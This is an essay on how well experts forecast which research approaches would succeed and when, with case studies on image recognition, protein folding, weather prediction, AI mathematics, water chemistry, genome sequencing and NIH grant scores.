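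*Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?* (Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues, 2021) dates the end of the first expansion of neural network research to the early 1960s, when the existing algorithms proved inefficient and unstable, although people often blame the book for the long decline that followed. A second wave of enthusiasm came after the invention of backpropagation, a better way to train networks with several layers. It also faded, because the networks rarely did much better than other methods and researchers lacked computing power and labelled data.

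The standard test for image recognition was the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest that began in 2010. Programs had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. The winners in 2010 and 2011 used features that researchers had designed by hand, and had error rates of about 28 and 26 per cent. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best team.

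Even then, specialists at the contest's workshop "vigorously debated" the result, according to Ross Girshick and colleagues, who wanted to know whether the network's success would carry over to the harder problem of locating objects within a scene. In late 2013 they used a similar network to raise the best score on a standard test of that problem by more than 30 per cent.

Minsky and Papert guessed wrong, but more than forty years passed before a major contest showed it. The enthusiasts of 1958 were right about which approach would eventually succeed, at least for recognising pictures, but a funder who believed their timetable would have waited half a century for that success.

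### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the chain's sequence cheaply, but finding its shape in the laboratory is slow and sometimes fails, so for decades they have tried to compute the shape from the sequence.

Physical simulation treats the protein as a collection of atoms that push and pull on each other, and searches for the arrangement with the least energy. There are far too many possible arrangements to try one by one. In 2011 D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory, used a purpose-built supercomputer to fold twelve small proteins in simulation, the largest with 80 amino acids. Many proteins have several hundred. *The Energy Computation Paradox and ab initio Protein Folding*, published the same year, reported that physics-based methods had struggled with chains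 of more than 100 amino acids.

The alternative was to learn from proteins whose shapes laboratories had already found. Proteins with a common ancestor usually fold similarly, so a relative whose shape is known makes a good template. When no template exists, a program can compare the sequences of many related proteins and look for positions that tend to mutate together, which suggests they touch in the folded chain.

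#### A blind contest

In the early 1990s several groups reported success at predicting protein structures but could not repeat it on real problems. Some of their "predictions" may have been of structures they already knew. John Moult of the University of Maryland and other scientists responded in 1994 with CASP, a contest that runs every two years. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues describe the process in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021). The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures are still unpublished, and sometimes still unsolved. Teams submit predictions, typically within three weeks, and assessors who know the teams only by number compare the predictions with the laboratory results.

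The main score measures how many amino acids are close to their true positions once the predicted and real structures have been laid over each other as well as possible:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

Here $P_1$ is the percentage within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), $P_2$ the percentage within 2, and so on. A prediction with 50, 70, 90 and 98 per cent inside the four limits scores 77. A score of about 20 is close to random, a score of 50 means the overall shape is right, and a score above 95 means the prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

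Physical methods did poorly in the contest from the start. In 1994, minimising a model's energy to improve it seemed only to make it worse. Later physical methods did impressively on some small proteins but, as Lupas and colleagues note, "did not scale to larger ones". Overall progress largely stopped between 2002 and 2016. Meanwhile, statisticians found better ways to tell direct contacts from indirect ones, and around 2016 Jinbo Xu's group showed that neural networks could improve the results considerably.

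#### What the participants expected

*AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), a blog post by Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who competed in the 2018 contest, records a "buzz" among some insiders beforehand that Xu's newest method would win. The winner was AlphaFold, from Google's AI company DeepMind, which had never entered before. Like Xu's method, AlphaFold used a neural network to predict the distances between amino acids. It also kept the network's uncertainty about each distance and added a conventional physics-based term when it searched for the final shape. The best scores on the hardest proteins rose from about 40 in 2016 to over 60. AlphaFold produced the best model for only about a third of the targets, but AlQuraishi estimated that it had roughly doubled the field's recent rate of progress.

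AlQuraishi then forecast that, if the trend continued, the average score for proteins without a template might reach about 85 in two more contests, or four years. He saw no real reason to expect it to continue without new ideas, and he thought people might have left the meeting too optimistic, since DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

Two years later, in 2020, a redesigned system called AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4 across all targets, and DeepMind reported a median of 87 for the hardest category. The rival teams' best models for the hardest proteins scored below 60. AlphaFold2 was best on 88 of 97 targets. DeepMind had trained a single network to go from the sequences to the finished structure, so that every part of it learned to improve the final answer.

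Some assessors suspected fraud when the predictions of "group 427" came in that August. One said the group was either close to solving the problem "or they cheated somehow". Lupas's laboratory had data from a protein whose structure it had failed to work out for almost ten years, so the assessors used it as a test, and group 427's model was good enough to solve the structure.

In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi admits that he underestimated DeepMind's system. When he heard that DeepMind would declare protein structure prediction solved, he assumed a median score of about 80. He had privately not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s, and he "might have even said" that such accuracy would need physical simulation. *AI revolutions in biology*, a 2021 commentary, says most people in the field had not expected a solution in their lifetimes.

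Apart from the figure of 85, these are recollections rather than dated forecasts. Still, hindsight bias would tend to make scientists understate their surprise, so those who say they were astonished are probably telling the truth.

Experts were surprised mostly by the speed of the change. Leading teams were already using neural networks in 2018, and physical simulation had been losing ground for two decades. Some of those teams misjudged how much physics the method would still need. The title of *Combined approaches from physics, statistics, and computer science*, a review published a few months before AlphaFold's debut, included the question of whether unity was strength. AlphaFold2 used less physics in 2020 than AlphaFold had in 2018. Simulation remains useful for studying how a protein folds, which AlphaFold2 does not explain.

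### Weather

Meteorologists have used computers to simulate the atmosphere since 1950. To make a forecast, they combine millions of observations into an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, called an analysis. A supercomputer then divides the atmosphere into boxes and steps the equations for air, heat and moisture forward in time. Everyone can later check the forecast against the same observed weather.

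Early learned forecasts did poorly on this test. In *Can Machines Learn to Predict Weather?*, Weyn, Durran and Caruana (2019) trained a network on past weather. It beat some simple baselines, such as assuming that nothing would change, up to three days ahead, but it could not beat a working forecast model. In 2020 researchers at the Technical University of Munich built a learned model that matched a physical model run on a very coarse grid, with cells about 210 kilometres across. They thought it would be "very difficult" to do better with the data then available.

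Schultz and colleagues at the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany published the fullest advance judgement in February 2021. They asked whether one neural network could replace the whole process, from raw observations to finished forecasts. They thought it "not inconceivable" that physical models would one day become obsolete, but said that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs" had to come first. They also expected success to "hinge on" building physical constraints, such as the conservation of mass, into the networks. They gave no date, and wrote that nobody could yet say whether machine learning would replace most of the existing systems.

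They were not hostile to learning. They complained that sceptics had tried very simple networks and then used the poor results to dismiss much more powerful ones. They also regretted that the field had few benchmark datasets on which machine-learning researchers could compete.

#### The overtaking

Huawei released its Pangu-Weather model in November 2022, 21 months after Schultz's paper, and published it the following July in *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*. On a standard measure of upper-air pressure five days ahead, Pangu-Weather's average error was 11 per cent lower than that of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) physical model (296.7 against 333.7), which is widely considered the best in the world. DeepMind's GraphCast, published in November 2023, beat the same physical model on 90 per cent of 1,380 combinations of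 weather variable, height and lead time. It could make a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single specialised chip, whereas a physical forecast can take hours on hundreds of computers.

Neither system enforced the conservation of mass or energy. Lang and Magnusson (2025) explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that such models learn to step from one analysis to the next, then forecast by repeatedly feeding their own output back in. The two systems also didn't need new observations. Huawei trained Pangu-Weather on 39 years of the same historical record that the Munich researchers had used in 2020, but used a much finer grid.

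ECMWF put its own learned model, AIFS, into operation on 25 February 2025, alongside its physical model, IFS. On 1 July it added a version that produces a range of possible forecasts. Three publications compare the two systems: Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*, ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, and Haiden's *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (2026). An earlier issue of ECMWF's newsletter reports tests of the first version of the multi-forecast system.

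| Forecast | Which system leads | By how much, or why |
|---|---|---|
| Most surface and upper-air quantities, several days to two weeks ahead | Learned | Errors typically 5–15% lower |
| Rain and snow | Learned | About 10% better, worth half a day to a day of extra warning |
| Position of tropical cyclones | Learned | Substantially smaller errors |
| Strength of tropical cyclones | Physical | The learned model makes storms too weak |
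| Winter temperature in mountainous areas | Physical | The learned model has larger errors |
| Temperature high in the atmosphere | Physical | The learned model was worse in its first version |
| Fine local detail | Physical | Its grid spacing is 9 km, against 31 km |

Weather forecasts improve slowly, so a lead of 5 to 15 per cent is substantial, though smaller than AlphaFold2's. Haiden puts the physical model's progress on near-surface temperature at about 1 per cent a year, and the learned model's extra skill at 10 to 15 per cent. By that measure, switching methods was worth at least ten years of ordinary progress. The physical model was also improving, and its November 2024 upgrade gave its multi-forecast system the biggest gain in upper-air skill since 2011.

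Magnusson warns that the learned system, though it captures extremes, misses the magnitude of some of them and is limited by the quality of its training data. Much of that data comes from the physical model, which ECMWF used to reconstruct past weather. The learned system also depends on the physical one in daily use, since even the 2026 version starts each forecast from the physical system's analysis, according to ECMWF.

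So the judgement of Schultz and colleagues has held up better on the question they actually asked, since networks have not yet replaced the whole forecasting process. However, they thought neural networks might be better suited to replacing the whole process than to replacing only the physical model in the middle. Networks replaced the physical model first, within two years, and ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a real-time trial of the complete replacement that started only this autumn. The Centre is also extending learned forecasts to longer periods, and Snell's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announced experimental ones for up to six weeks ahead.

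### Mathematics

In mathematics, the recent contest has been between two learned approaches. Some researchers trained systems to write formal proofs in languages such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. These systems can learn by trial and error because the computer can determine with certainty whether an attempt has worked, but mathematicians have written relatively little in Lean for them to learn from. Other researchers trained language models to reason in ordinary language. These models can learn from an enormous amount of text, but a fluent argument may hide a mistake.

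The common benchmark was the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. Contestants work on three problems in each of two sessions, which last four and a half hours each.

#### A recorded disagreement

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, both forecast whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives an 8 per cent chance that one would do so between 2022 and 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16 per cent. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, and a roughly 20 per cent chance that one would win bronze or silver.

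Christiano thought that he and the other bettor favoured similar methods. He described their bet as "mostly just a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in. One reader replied that most people in deep learning would give a probability above 16 per cent, and Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy.

Google DeepMind came within one point of gold in 2024 using formal proofs. Experts translated the problems into Lean, AlphaProof searched for proofs, and a second system handled geometry. The two systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, but took up to three days on some of them. Hand-built methods were still useful in geometry. In April 2024, another team raised the record on a set of 30 Olympiad geometry problems to 27 by adding Wu's method, an algebraic procedure from the 1970s, to a learned system.

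A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores with language models that read the questions and wrote their proofs in English. Each solved five of the six problems within the time limit, for 35 points. DeepMind had used a different approach the year before. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet.

Yudkowsky had given an AI a 16 per cent chance of winning gold and Christiano had given it 8 per cent, so by Christiano's own reckoning Yudkowsky earned one "bit" of credit, since $\log_2(16/8) = 1$. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit. But Yudkowsky had also thought gold unlikely, only less so than Christiano.

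Christiano did better on the hardest problem. He had written a rule for choosing the "hardest" problem that replaced problem 6 with problem 3 if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. That was the case in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five students solved, but failed problem 3. In 2025 the hardest was problem 6, and neither company's models solved it.

In a 2022 reply to Christiano, a former silver medallist who had served on the jury of a similar contest wrote that, with a favourable set of problems, a dedicated AI might score 35 points while being nowhere near able to solve a hard combinatorics problem at the end. The 2025 models scored 35 and missed that kind of problem, but they were general language models rather than the specialised solvers for particular types of question that the commenter had imagined.

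Few of the early forecasters seem to have asked which approach would win an IMO gold medal first. Christiano and Yudkowsky's wager drew on the terms of the IMO Grand Challenge, which called for formal proofs. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, another early wager, was also about the date.

#### The two routes join

The routes had never been completely separate. DeepMind had used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean so that AlphaProof would have enough to train on. In 2025 the start-up Harmonic reached a gold-level score with a system called Aristotle, which planned its arguments in ordinary language, broke them into small steps and proved the steps in Lean. By January 2026, people and AI systems working together had produced Lean proofs of previously open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to a timeline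 from the Lean FRO, which develops Lean.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's general-purpose language model, and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean.

Nobody could have refereed an argument of that length in the usual way. With Lean, people need to check only that the theorem's statement means what it should, and software checks the steps. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did this in a day. Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Lean's standard library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several independent programs then checked the proof,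 including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false one.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that a separate set of checks also found no errors. He was meanwhile using several AI systems to write a version of the proof that people could follow. His draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove outright. Mathematicians normally write a proof for each other first and formalise it years later, if at all, but here the formal proof was complete while the readable one was still in progress.

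A system that wrote only in English could win an Olympiad gold medal because a few examiners could read its five short proofs. Mathematicians could not have trusted a proof of 17 million lines from a language model without a program to check it. The formal approach, which makes such checking possible, therefore looks like a poor choice when judged in July 2025 and a very good one when judged sixteen months later.

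### Wrong about the approach or wrong about the date?

Of the predictions above, only Minsky and Papert's was plainly wrong about which approach had a future. Many specialists in the other fields already thought learning was promising, but they misjudged how soon it would overtake hand-built methods or what help it would need. Protein scientists and meteorologists both tended to overrate the importance of adding physics, perhaps because physics was what they knew best.

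Experts got the dates wrong partly because they extrapolated from the work of people already in the field. DeepMind, Huawei and OpenAI arrived with large engineering teams and far more computing power than most academic groups could afford. AlQuraishi had noticed this in 2018 but still treated DeepMind's arrival as a one-off gain. To forecast protein scores better, experts would have had to predict how much effort DeepMind would put in next. This explanation does not fit ImageNet, which three academics won using two graphics cards.

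These four contests do not show that experts should simply predict earlier dates. Rosenblatt's admirers were decades too early, as were many later enthusiasts for neural networks. The contests are also a biased sample, since they are well known because learned methods did so well in them. Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) argues that general methods which exploit growing computing power keep winning. A handful of famous victories cannot settle how far that holds, which is part of the dispute over scaling language models.

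Misjudging when an approach will succeed can harm researchers who must commit years of work as much as misjudging which approach will succeed. One doctoral student had chosen to work on protein structure prediction, believing it would need several more years of work along many lines. Three days after the 2020 protein results were announced, the student wrote on Blopig, the blog of an Oxford research group, "I may now need to change topics."

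## Does one approach usually win, or do rivals merge?

Some rivals in earlier contests ended up working together, like the three uranium processes that the Manhattan Project ran in sequence. If that is common, forecasters may be wrong to look for a single winner, and funders who drop the apparent losers early may lose part of the eventual solution. This section examines two scientific cases, how chemists worked out the composition of water and how biologists read the human genome.

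### Why the two gases came out in different places

In 1800, soon after Alessandro Volta invented the battery, William Nicholson and Anthony Carlisle passed an electric current through water in London. Hydrogen bubbled up at the wire from the battery's negative pole and oxygen at the wire from the positive pole. The experiment seemed to prove Antoine Lavoisier's claim, made in the 1780s, that water is a compound of these two gases.

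It also created a puzzle, which the philosopher Hasok Chang calls the "distance problem" in *Is Water H2O?* (2012). If the current split each particle of water into hydrogen and oxygen, both gases should have appeared in the same place. Instead, they came out inches apart, and nobody could see anything pass between the wires.

Chemists had several explanations:

- Johann Ritter thought that water was an element after all. Water combined with negative electricity at one wire to make hydrogen, and with positive electricity at the other to make oxygen.
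- Gaspard Monge thought that the current drew one ingredient out of the water around each wire and left a surplus of the other behind.
- Others thought that the current seized one half of a water particle and carried it invisibly to the far wire.
- Theodor Grotthuss proposed a chain of water particles in 1806. The negative wire takes the hydrogen from the nearest particle, the abandoned oxygen takes hydrogen from its neighbour, and so on down the line until a spare oxygen comes free at the positive wire.

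None of these explanations was convincing, according to Chang's lecture *Water* (2012). Most chemists sided with Lavoisier anyway, and Ritter's theory was "not so much refuted as repelled and excluded". Those chemists worked with several of the other explanations for most of the century.

In the 1880s the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius proposed that the liquid contains free charged particles, or ions, before anyone switches on the current. Each wire collects ions of the opposite charge from the liquid around it. The hydrogen and oxygen can therefore appear far apart, because they need not come from the same particle.

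Chang traces the ingredients of this theory to three rival systems. The charged parts came from Jöns Jacob Berzelius, who held that opposite electric charges hold compounds together. Michael Faraday weakened the assumption that the wires attract molecules from a distance and so pull them apart. Rudolf Clausius argued that molecules in a liquid keep colliding and that some break up without any applied electricity. This explained why even a very weak battery can drive a current through a solution, which would be impossible if the battery first had to tear the molecules apart.

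When Arrhenius told his professor, Per Cleve, about his new theory, Cleve called it very interesting and said goodbye. Arrhenius recalled, in a passage Chang quotes, that Cleve later explained that he had judged the theory by the statistics, since people form a great many theories and they are "almost all certain to be wrong". This was a reasonable forecast, though Arrhenius went on to win the Nobel Prize in 1903.

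### HO or H2O?

Chemists who accepted that water was a compound still had to find out how many atoms of each element it contained. They could weigh the ingredients, and found that 1 gram of hydrogen combines with about 8 grams of oxygen. If a molecule of water has $a$ atoms of hydrogen and $b$ of oxygen, then

$$\frac{\text{weight of an oxygen atom}}{\text{weight of a hydrogen atom}} = 8 \times \frac{a}{b}$$

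If the formula for water is HO, an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom. If it is H2O, an oxygen atom weighs 16 times as much. Both formulas fit the measurements equally well. Chemists needed the atomic weights to work out the formula, and vice versa. John Dalton, who published his atomic theory in 1808, chose HO but admitted he could not be certain.

Chang distinguishes five systems that chemists used over the next half-century, each handling the problem differently. Some chemists used only combining weights, which were enough for much practical analysis. Others measured gases. In 1811 Amedeo Avogadro suggested that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules. Since two volumes of hydrogen combine with one of oxygen, the formula for water should be H2O. But the reaction produces two volumes of steam, so every oxygen molecule would have to contain at least two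 atoms and split in half. Followers of Berzelius objected that two oxygen atoms would have the same charge and repel each other.

A third group classified compounds by which parts could replace which. They found they could replace the hydrogen in water in two equal steps, which makes sense if a molecule has two hydrogen atoms but not if it has one. This work led to the idea of valency, the number of bonds an atom can form, such as two for oxygen and four for carbon. The resulting formulas agreed with those from gas volumes, and by the 1860s most chemists accepted H2O.

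The agreement was persuasive because the methods depended on different assumptions. If Avogadro had been wrong about gases, there would have been no reason to expect the replacement experiments to be wrong in the same way. Chemists using only one of these methods could have found the right formula, as Avogadro did, but it would have been much harder for them to know it was right.

### Many systems or one?

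Chang concludes that scientists should deliberately cultivate several systems in the same field. *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (Kusch, 2015) sorts the advantages Chang claims into two kinds. The benefits of toleration come from letting rivals exist. They include insurance against the failure of any one system and the chance to use each where it works best, as physicists do with Newton's mechanics and quantum mechanics. The benefits of interaction arise when scientists combine rival systems, borrow each other's results or compete.

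The distinction matters to a funder because two teams that never speak can insure against each other's failure, but combining approaches takes someone like Arrhenius, who knows what several camps have found. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022), the AI safety researcher Adam Shimi cites the ions and the formulas as discoveries that came from combining partly correct approaches.

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn made the best-known case for concentrating on one approach in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that a mature science normally works within one shared framework, or paradigm. Researchers who share a paradigm don't have to keep defending their starting points, so they can spend years on detailed problems, or on instruments that would be pointless if the framework were wrong.

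Commitment to a framework can also help scientists discover that it is failing, because they need precise predictions to notice a small discrepancy. After generations of refining calculations based on Newton's theory, astronomers could tell that Mercury's orbit was turning faster than the theory predicted, by about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) per century. Einstein's theory of general relativity later explained the difference.

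Comparative linguistics shows how far one method can go without help from a rival school. Linguists reconstruct lost languages by comparing related words, such as Latin *pater* and *piscis* with English *father* and *fish*, and looking for regular changes in sound. In 1879 Ferdinand de Saussure used vowel patterns in Indo-European languages to argue that their common ancestor had contained sounds that no known descendant had kept. Scholars deciphered Hittite, an ancient language of Anatolia, during the First World War, and in 1927 Jerzy Kuryłowicz pointed out that it had a consonant in several of the places where Saussure's theory required one.

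These examples don't show which policy is better on average. Chang discusses episodes that favour pluralism, and linguistics supports concentration because its method turned out to be sound. But Dalton's followers could have concentrated just as hard on HO, the wrong formula for water. Kuhn's argument is strongest once a field has a method that keeps making correct predictions, and chemists in 1820 had no comparable method for working out formulas.

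### Would one system have been enough?

Chang argues that Arrhenius could not have made his breakthrough if one system had had a monopoly, but adds that it might have happened in another form or by another path. This qualification weakens the argument considerably, because almost every discovery depends on its history in that sense. A funder wants to know whether a field with fewer systems would have reached an equally good theory, and how much later.

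In 1887, the year Arrhenius published his full theory, the physicist Max Planck independently concluded that dissolved salts break up. He started from thermodynamics and the fact that salts lower the freezing point of water more than they would if their molecules stayed whole. This suggests that chemists did not need Arrhenius's particular combination of ideas to reach this conclusion. It does not show that a single system would have been enough, because Planck also drew on measurements and theories from a varied field.

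Better evidence would come from comparing isolated communities, some with one system and some with several. Nineteenth-century chemists were not isolated enough for this comparison, because they read each other's work closely.

The difficulty is worse for a theory that chemists abandoned. Chang believes that they gave up too early on phlogiston, a substance thought to escape from burning materials. Kusch replies that the theory's supporters never shared a single system, which undermines any claim about what that system would have produced if chemists had kept working on it. He also thinks that they had good reasons to abandon the theory. Richard Kirwan, one of its ablest defenders, conceded in 1791 because he knew of no clear experiment showing a reaction that his version required.

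To settle such questions, scientists would have to work on a problem with one approach, work on it again with two, and check both results against the correct answer. Genome researchers came close to doing this, though nobody had planned it.

### Two ways to read a genome

The human genome is about 3 billion chemical "letters" long, and the machines of the 1990s could read only about 500 at a time. Biologists therefore had to read millions of fragments and use computers to join them where they overlapped. The main obstacle was that many sequences recur in the genome, so a fragment could appear to fit in several places.

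The publicly funded Human Genome Project used a clone-by-clone method:

1. Biologists mapped landmarks along the chromosomes, about one for every 100,000 letters.
2. They cut the DNA into pieces of roughly 130,000 letters and copied each piece in bacteria. The copies are called clones.
3. They used the landmarks to choose overlapping clones that covered each region.
4. They broke each clone into random fragments, read them and reassembled that clone by computer.
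5. They went back to the stored fragments to fill gaps and correct errors, a stage called finishing, and then joined neighbouring clones.

In *Human Whole-Genome Shotgun Sequencing* (1997), James Weber and Eugene Myers proposed skipping the clones:

1. Biologists would break the DNA of several people directly into random fragments, some around 1,000 letters long and others 5,000 to 20,000.
2. They would read both ends of each fragment until they had ten times as many letters as the genome contains.
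3. A computer would join overlapping reads across the whole genome at once.
4. It would use the paired ends, which lie a roughly known distance apart, to link the joined stretches across gaps and repeats. The linked groups are called scaffolds.
5. Biologists would place the scaffolds on the chromosomes using the landmarks, and fill the remaining gaps.

Weber and Myers estimated that the clone method would take seven years and $900 million. They calculated that three years at the same annual budget would pay for all the raw data their own method needed and leave $90 million for computing, although finishing would cost extra. Their computer simulation left only about 16,000 short gaps in the sequence.

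Philip Green of the University of Washington replied in the same issue of *Genome Research* with *Against a Whole-Genome Shotgun* (1997). He objected that the simulation spread repeats evenly through the genome and simply assumed that the computer would join most overlapping reads correctly. Real repeats cluster, and some long duplicated stretches are more than 99.9 per cent identical. He also challenged the costs. Reading random fragments accounted for up to 70 per cent of the clone method's cost, with each letter read about seven times. Reading each letter ten times would therefore cost

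$$70\% \times \frac{10}{7} = 100\%$$

of the clone method's whole budget before any finishing had begun.

Green concluded that there was "no reason to switch" to the whole-genome method. His most serious objection was that biologists using it might not discover problems until the end, when they would have to scrap the entire project, whereas with clones they would discover problems early, one clone at a time. He thought that even a pilot study could not settle the matter, because the problems grew with the size of the region. Nor was success with bacteria reassuring, since bacteria have few repeats.

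A precedent supported Weber and Myers's case. About ten years earlier, Fred Blattner had proposed the whole-genome method for both humans and the bacterium *E. coli*, and his colleagues had ignored him. By 1997 nobody would have considered using any other method to sequence a bacterium.

### The race and the disputed draft

The public project kept its clone-based method. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter set up a company, Celera Genomics, to try the whole-genome method, and aimed to finish within three years, four years ahead of the public project. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the public project's data-sharing rules, records open calls to end the project's federal funding. Celera's bold promise nearly ended the clone-based approach before anyone knew whether the company could deliver. Instead, the public project asked for more money and made a rough draft its first priority, according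 to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*.

Both teams published drafts in February 2001. Celera had produced 27 million reads in nine months, enough to cover the genome about five times. It explained in *The sequence of the human genome* (2001) that it had also cut the public project's sequence into 550-letter segments and fed these into its own assembly.

Waterston, Lander and Sulston, three leaders of the public project, objected the following year in *On the sequencing of the human genome* (2002). They pointed out that the segments were not random. Celera had spaced them evenly, with each overlapping the next by half, so a computer could put the public sequence back together. The three leaders tested this on the finished sequence of chromosome 22. Myers, Sutton and colleagues replied for Celera in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome* (2002) with a test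 under more realistic conditions.

| Team | What the computer had to reassemble | Half the sequence was in pieces at least this long (letters) |
|---|---|---|
| Public project | Chromosome 22, evenly spaced segments covering it twice | 421,000 |
| Public project | Chromosome 22, random segments covering it five times | 11,000 |
| Celera | Chromosome 22, evenly spaced, only exact overlaps allowed | 2,488,500 |
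| Celera | The same, with some errors allowed in the overlaps | 256,000 |
| Celera | The same, mixed with segments from the rest of the genome | 20,400 |
| Celera | All the public project's data, mostly rough draft | 6,800 |

Each team was partly right. Even spacing preserved a lot of information where the public sequence was already good, but most of the public sequence was not. In Celera's last test, the computer produced about 2.1 million pieces, three times as many as the public data had contained before Celera cut the data up. Myers and colleagues said that Celera's paired reads had supplied the long-range order, but conceded that neither of the company's published assemblies was a completely "pure" use of the whole-genome method. The 2001 paper therefore could not show how well that method would have worked alone.

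### Celera's data alone

Celera had already run a much better test in December 2001, when it assembled the genome again with improved software, using its own reads and 104,000 pairs of publicly available clone ends. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (Istrail, Sutton and colleagues, 2004) compared the result with the public project's nearly complete 2003 sequence. Celera's assembly reproduced 92.7 per cent of the public sequence and filled some of its remaining gaps. The order and direction of the pieces agreed for 97 per cent of the matching sequence.

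Green was wrong to doubt that the method could produce a useful human genome, but he was right that repeats would be a problem. Celera's assembly contained 69.5 million letters of the long duplicated stretches, while the public sequence contained 152.3 million. Biologists could measure this shortfall so precisely only because the public project had continued sequencing clone by clone.

Waterston and colleagues report that Venter had expected fewer than 5,000 unbroken stretches of sequence if Celera read each letter ten times. Maynard Olson, a geneticist on the public side, had expected more than 100,000 separate components that biologists would have to place on the chromosomes individually. Celera's first whole-genome assembly, which included the public data, had 118,968 scaffolds, which seemed to bear out Olson's forecast. The December 2001 assembly had only 4,940 scaffolds. It also had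 211,493 unbroken stretches, far more than Venter had forecast, though Celera had read each letter only about five times. Anyone who judged the method by its first assembly would have badly underrated it.

### What sequencers did next

For the mouse, the public researchers used both methods, assembling a whole-genome draft first and then working through the clones. *Meeting Highlights* (Wixon, 2001) reports that they had not yet settled on the best ratio of the two. By December 2002 the whole-genome method was conventional, and *Shotgun sequencing comes of age* (Powledge, 2002) described the mouse draft as better than the first human one. *Lineage-Specific Biology Revealed by a Finished Genome Assembly of the Mouse* (2009) explains that the sequencing centres finished the mouse genome by reading each clone only moderately thoroughly and using whole-genome reads to make up the rest.

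The sequencing methods merged easily because one team could use another's output, as with the wartime uranium processes. A computer can join DNA sequences produced by different methods if both teams share their data. NASA could not combine its Moon flight plans this way because each crew could fly only one of them. It may therefore be easier to predict whether rivals can merge than which will win.

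A combination of two newer sequencing methods later improved on the mixture of clones and whole-genome reads. Two decades after the first drafts, the public project's human sequence still had gaps and poorly resolved stretches totalling about 200 million letters. In 2022 a consortium published the first complete sequence of a human genome, apart from the Y chromosome, which it added a year later. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* (Taylor, Eizenga and colleagues, 2024) explains that the consortium used two new machines. One read about 20,000 letters at a time with more than 99.9 per cent accuracy. The other was only about 98 per cent accurate but could read 100,000 letters or more. The consortium assembled most of the genome from the accurate reads and used the longer ones to join the pieces across the worst repeats.

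Reads of that length could do much of what clones had been used for. Weber and Myers had been right that biologists could one day assemble a whole human genome without first dividing it into clones, but a complete assembly required machines that nobody had in 1997.

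## How accurate are forecasts of research success when they are scored?

The genome race produced both good and bad forecasts, but a few famous contests don't show how often experts are right. To measure this, researchers have collected predictions about large numbers of grants, trials, prices and experiments and compared them with the results.

A forecaster's score must be compared with a baseline, the score someone could get without any insight. If 80 per cent of new drugs fail, a forecaster who always predicts failure will be right 80 per cent of the time.

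### Grant reviewers

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks panels of scientists to score research proposals. It converts the scores into percentiles, where 0 is the best, and mostly funds proposals in that order until the money runs out. In 2015 two economists compared the percentiles of 137,215 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008 with the papers and patents that followed.

They compared grants from the same field and year whose applicants had similar publications, experience, earlier funding and institutions. A score about 10 points worse (one standard deviation) was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer papers and 14 per cent fewer patents. The reviewers had apparently noticed something about the proposals that was not in the applicants' CVs.

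Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the percentile accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17 per cent produced no citations.

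The two findings come from the same data and don't contradict each other. In Fang's group, each percentile point was worth about 9.6 citations on average. A grant scored at 2 could therefore expect about 170 more citations than one scored at 20, which is more than the median grant received. But individual grants varied enormously, with a standard deviation of about 605 citations. The scores themselves had a standard deviation of only about 5.6 points, because the group left out the weaker proposals. The share of the variation that a straight-line relationship explains is

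$$r^2 = \left(\frac{9.6 \times 5.6}{605}\right)^2 \approx 0.008$$

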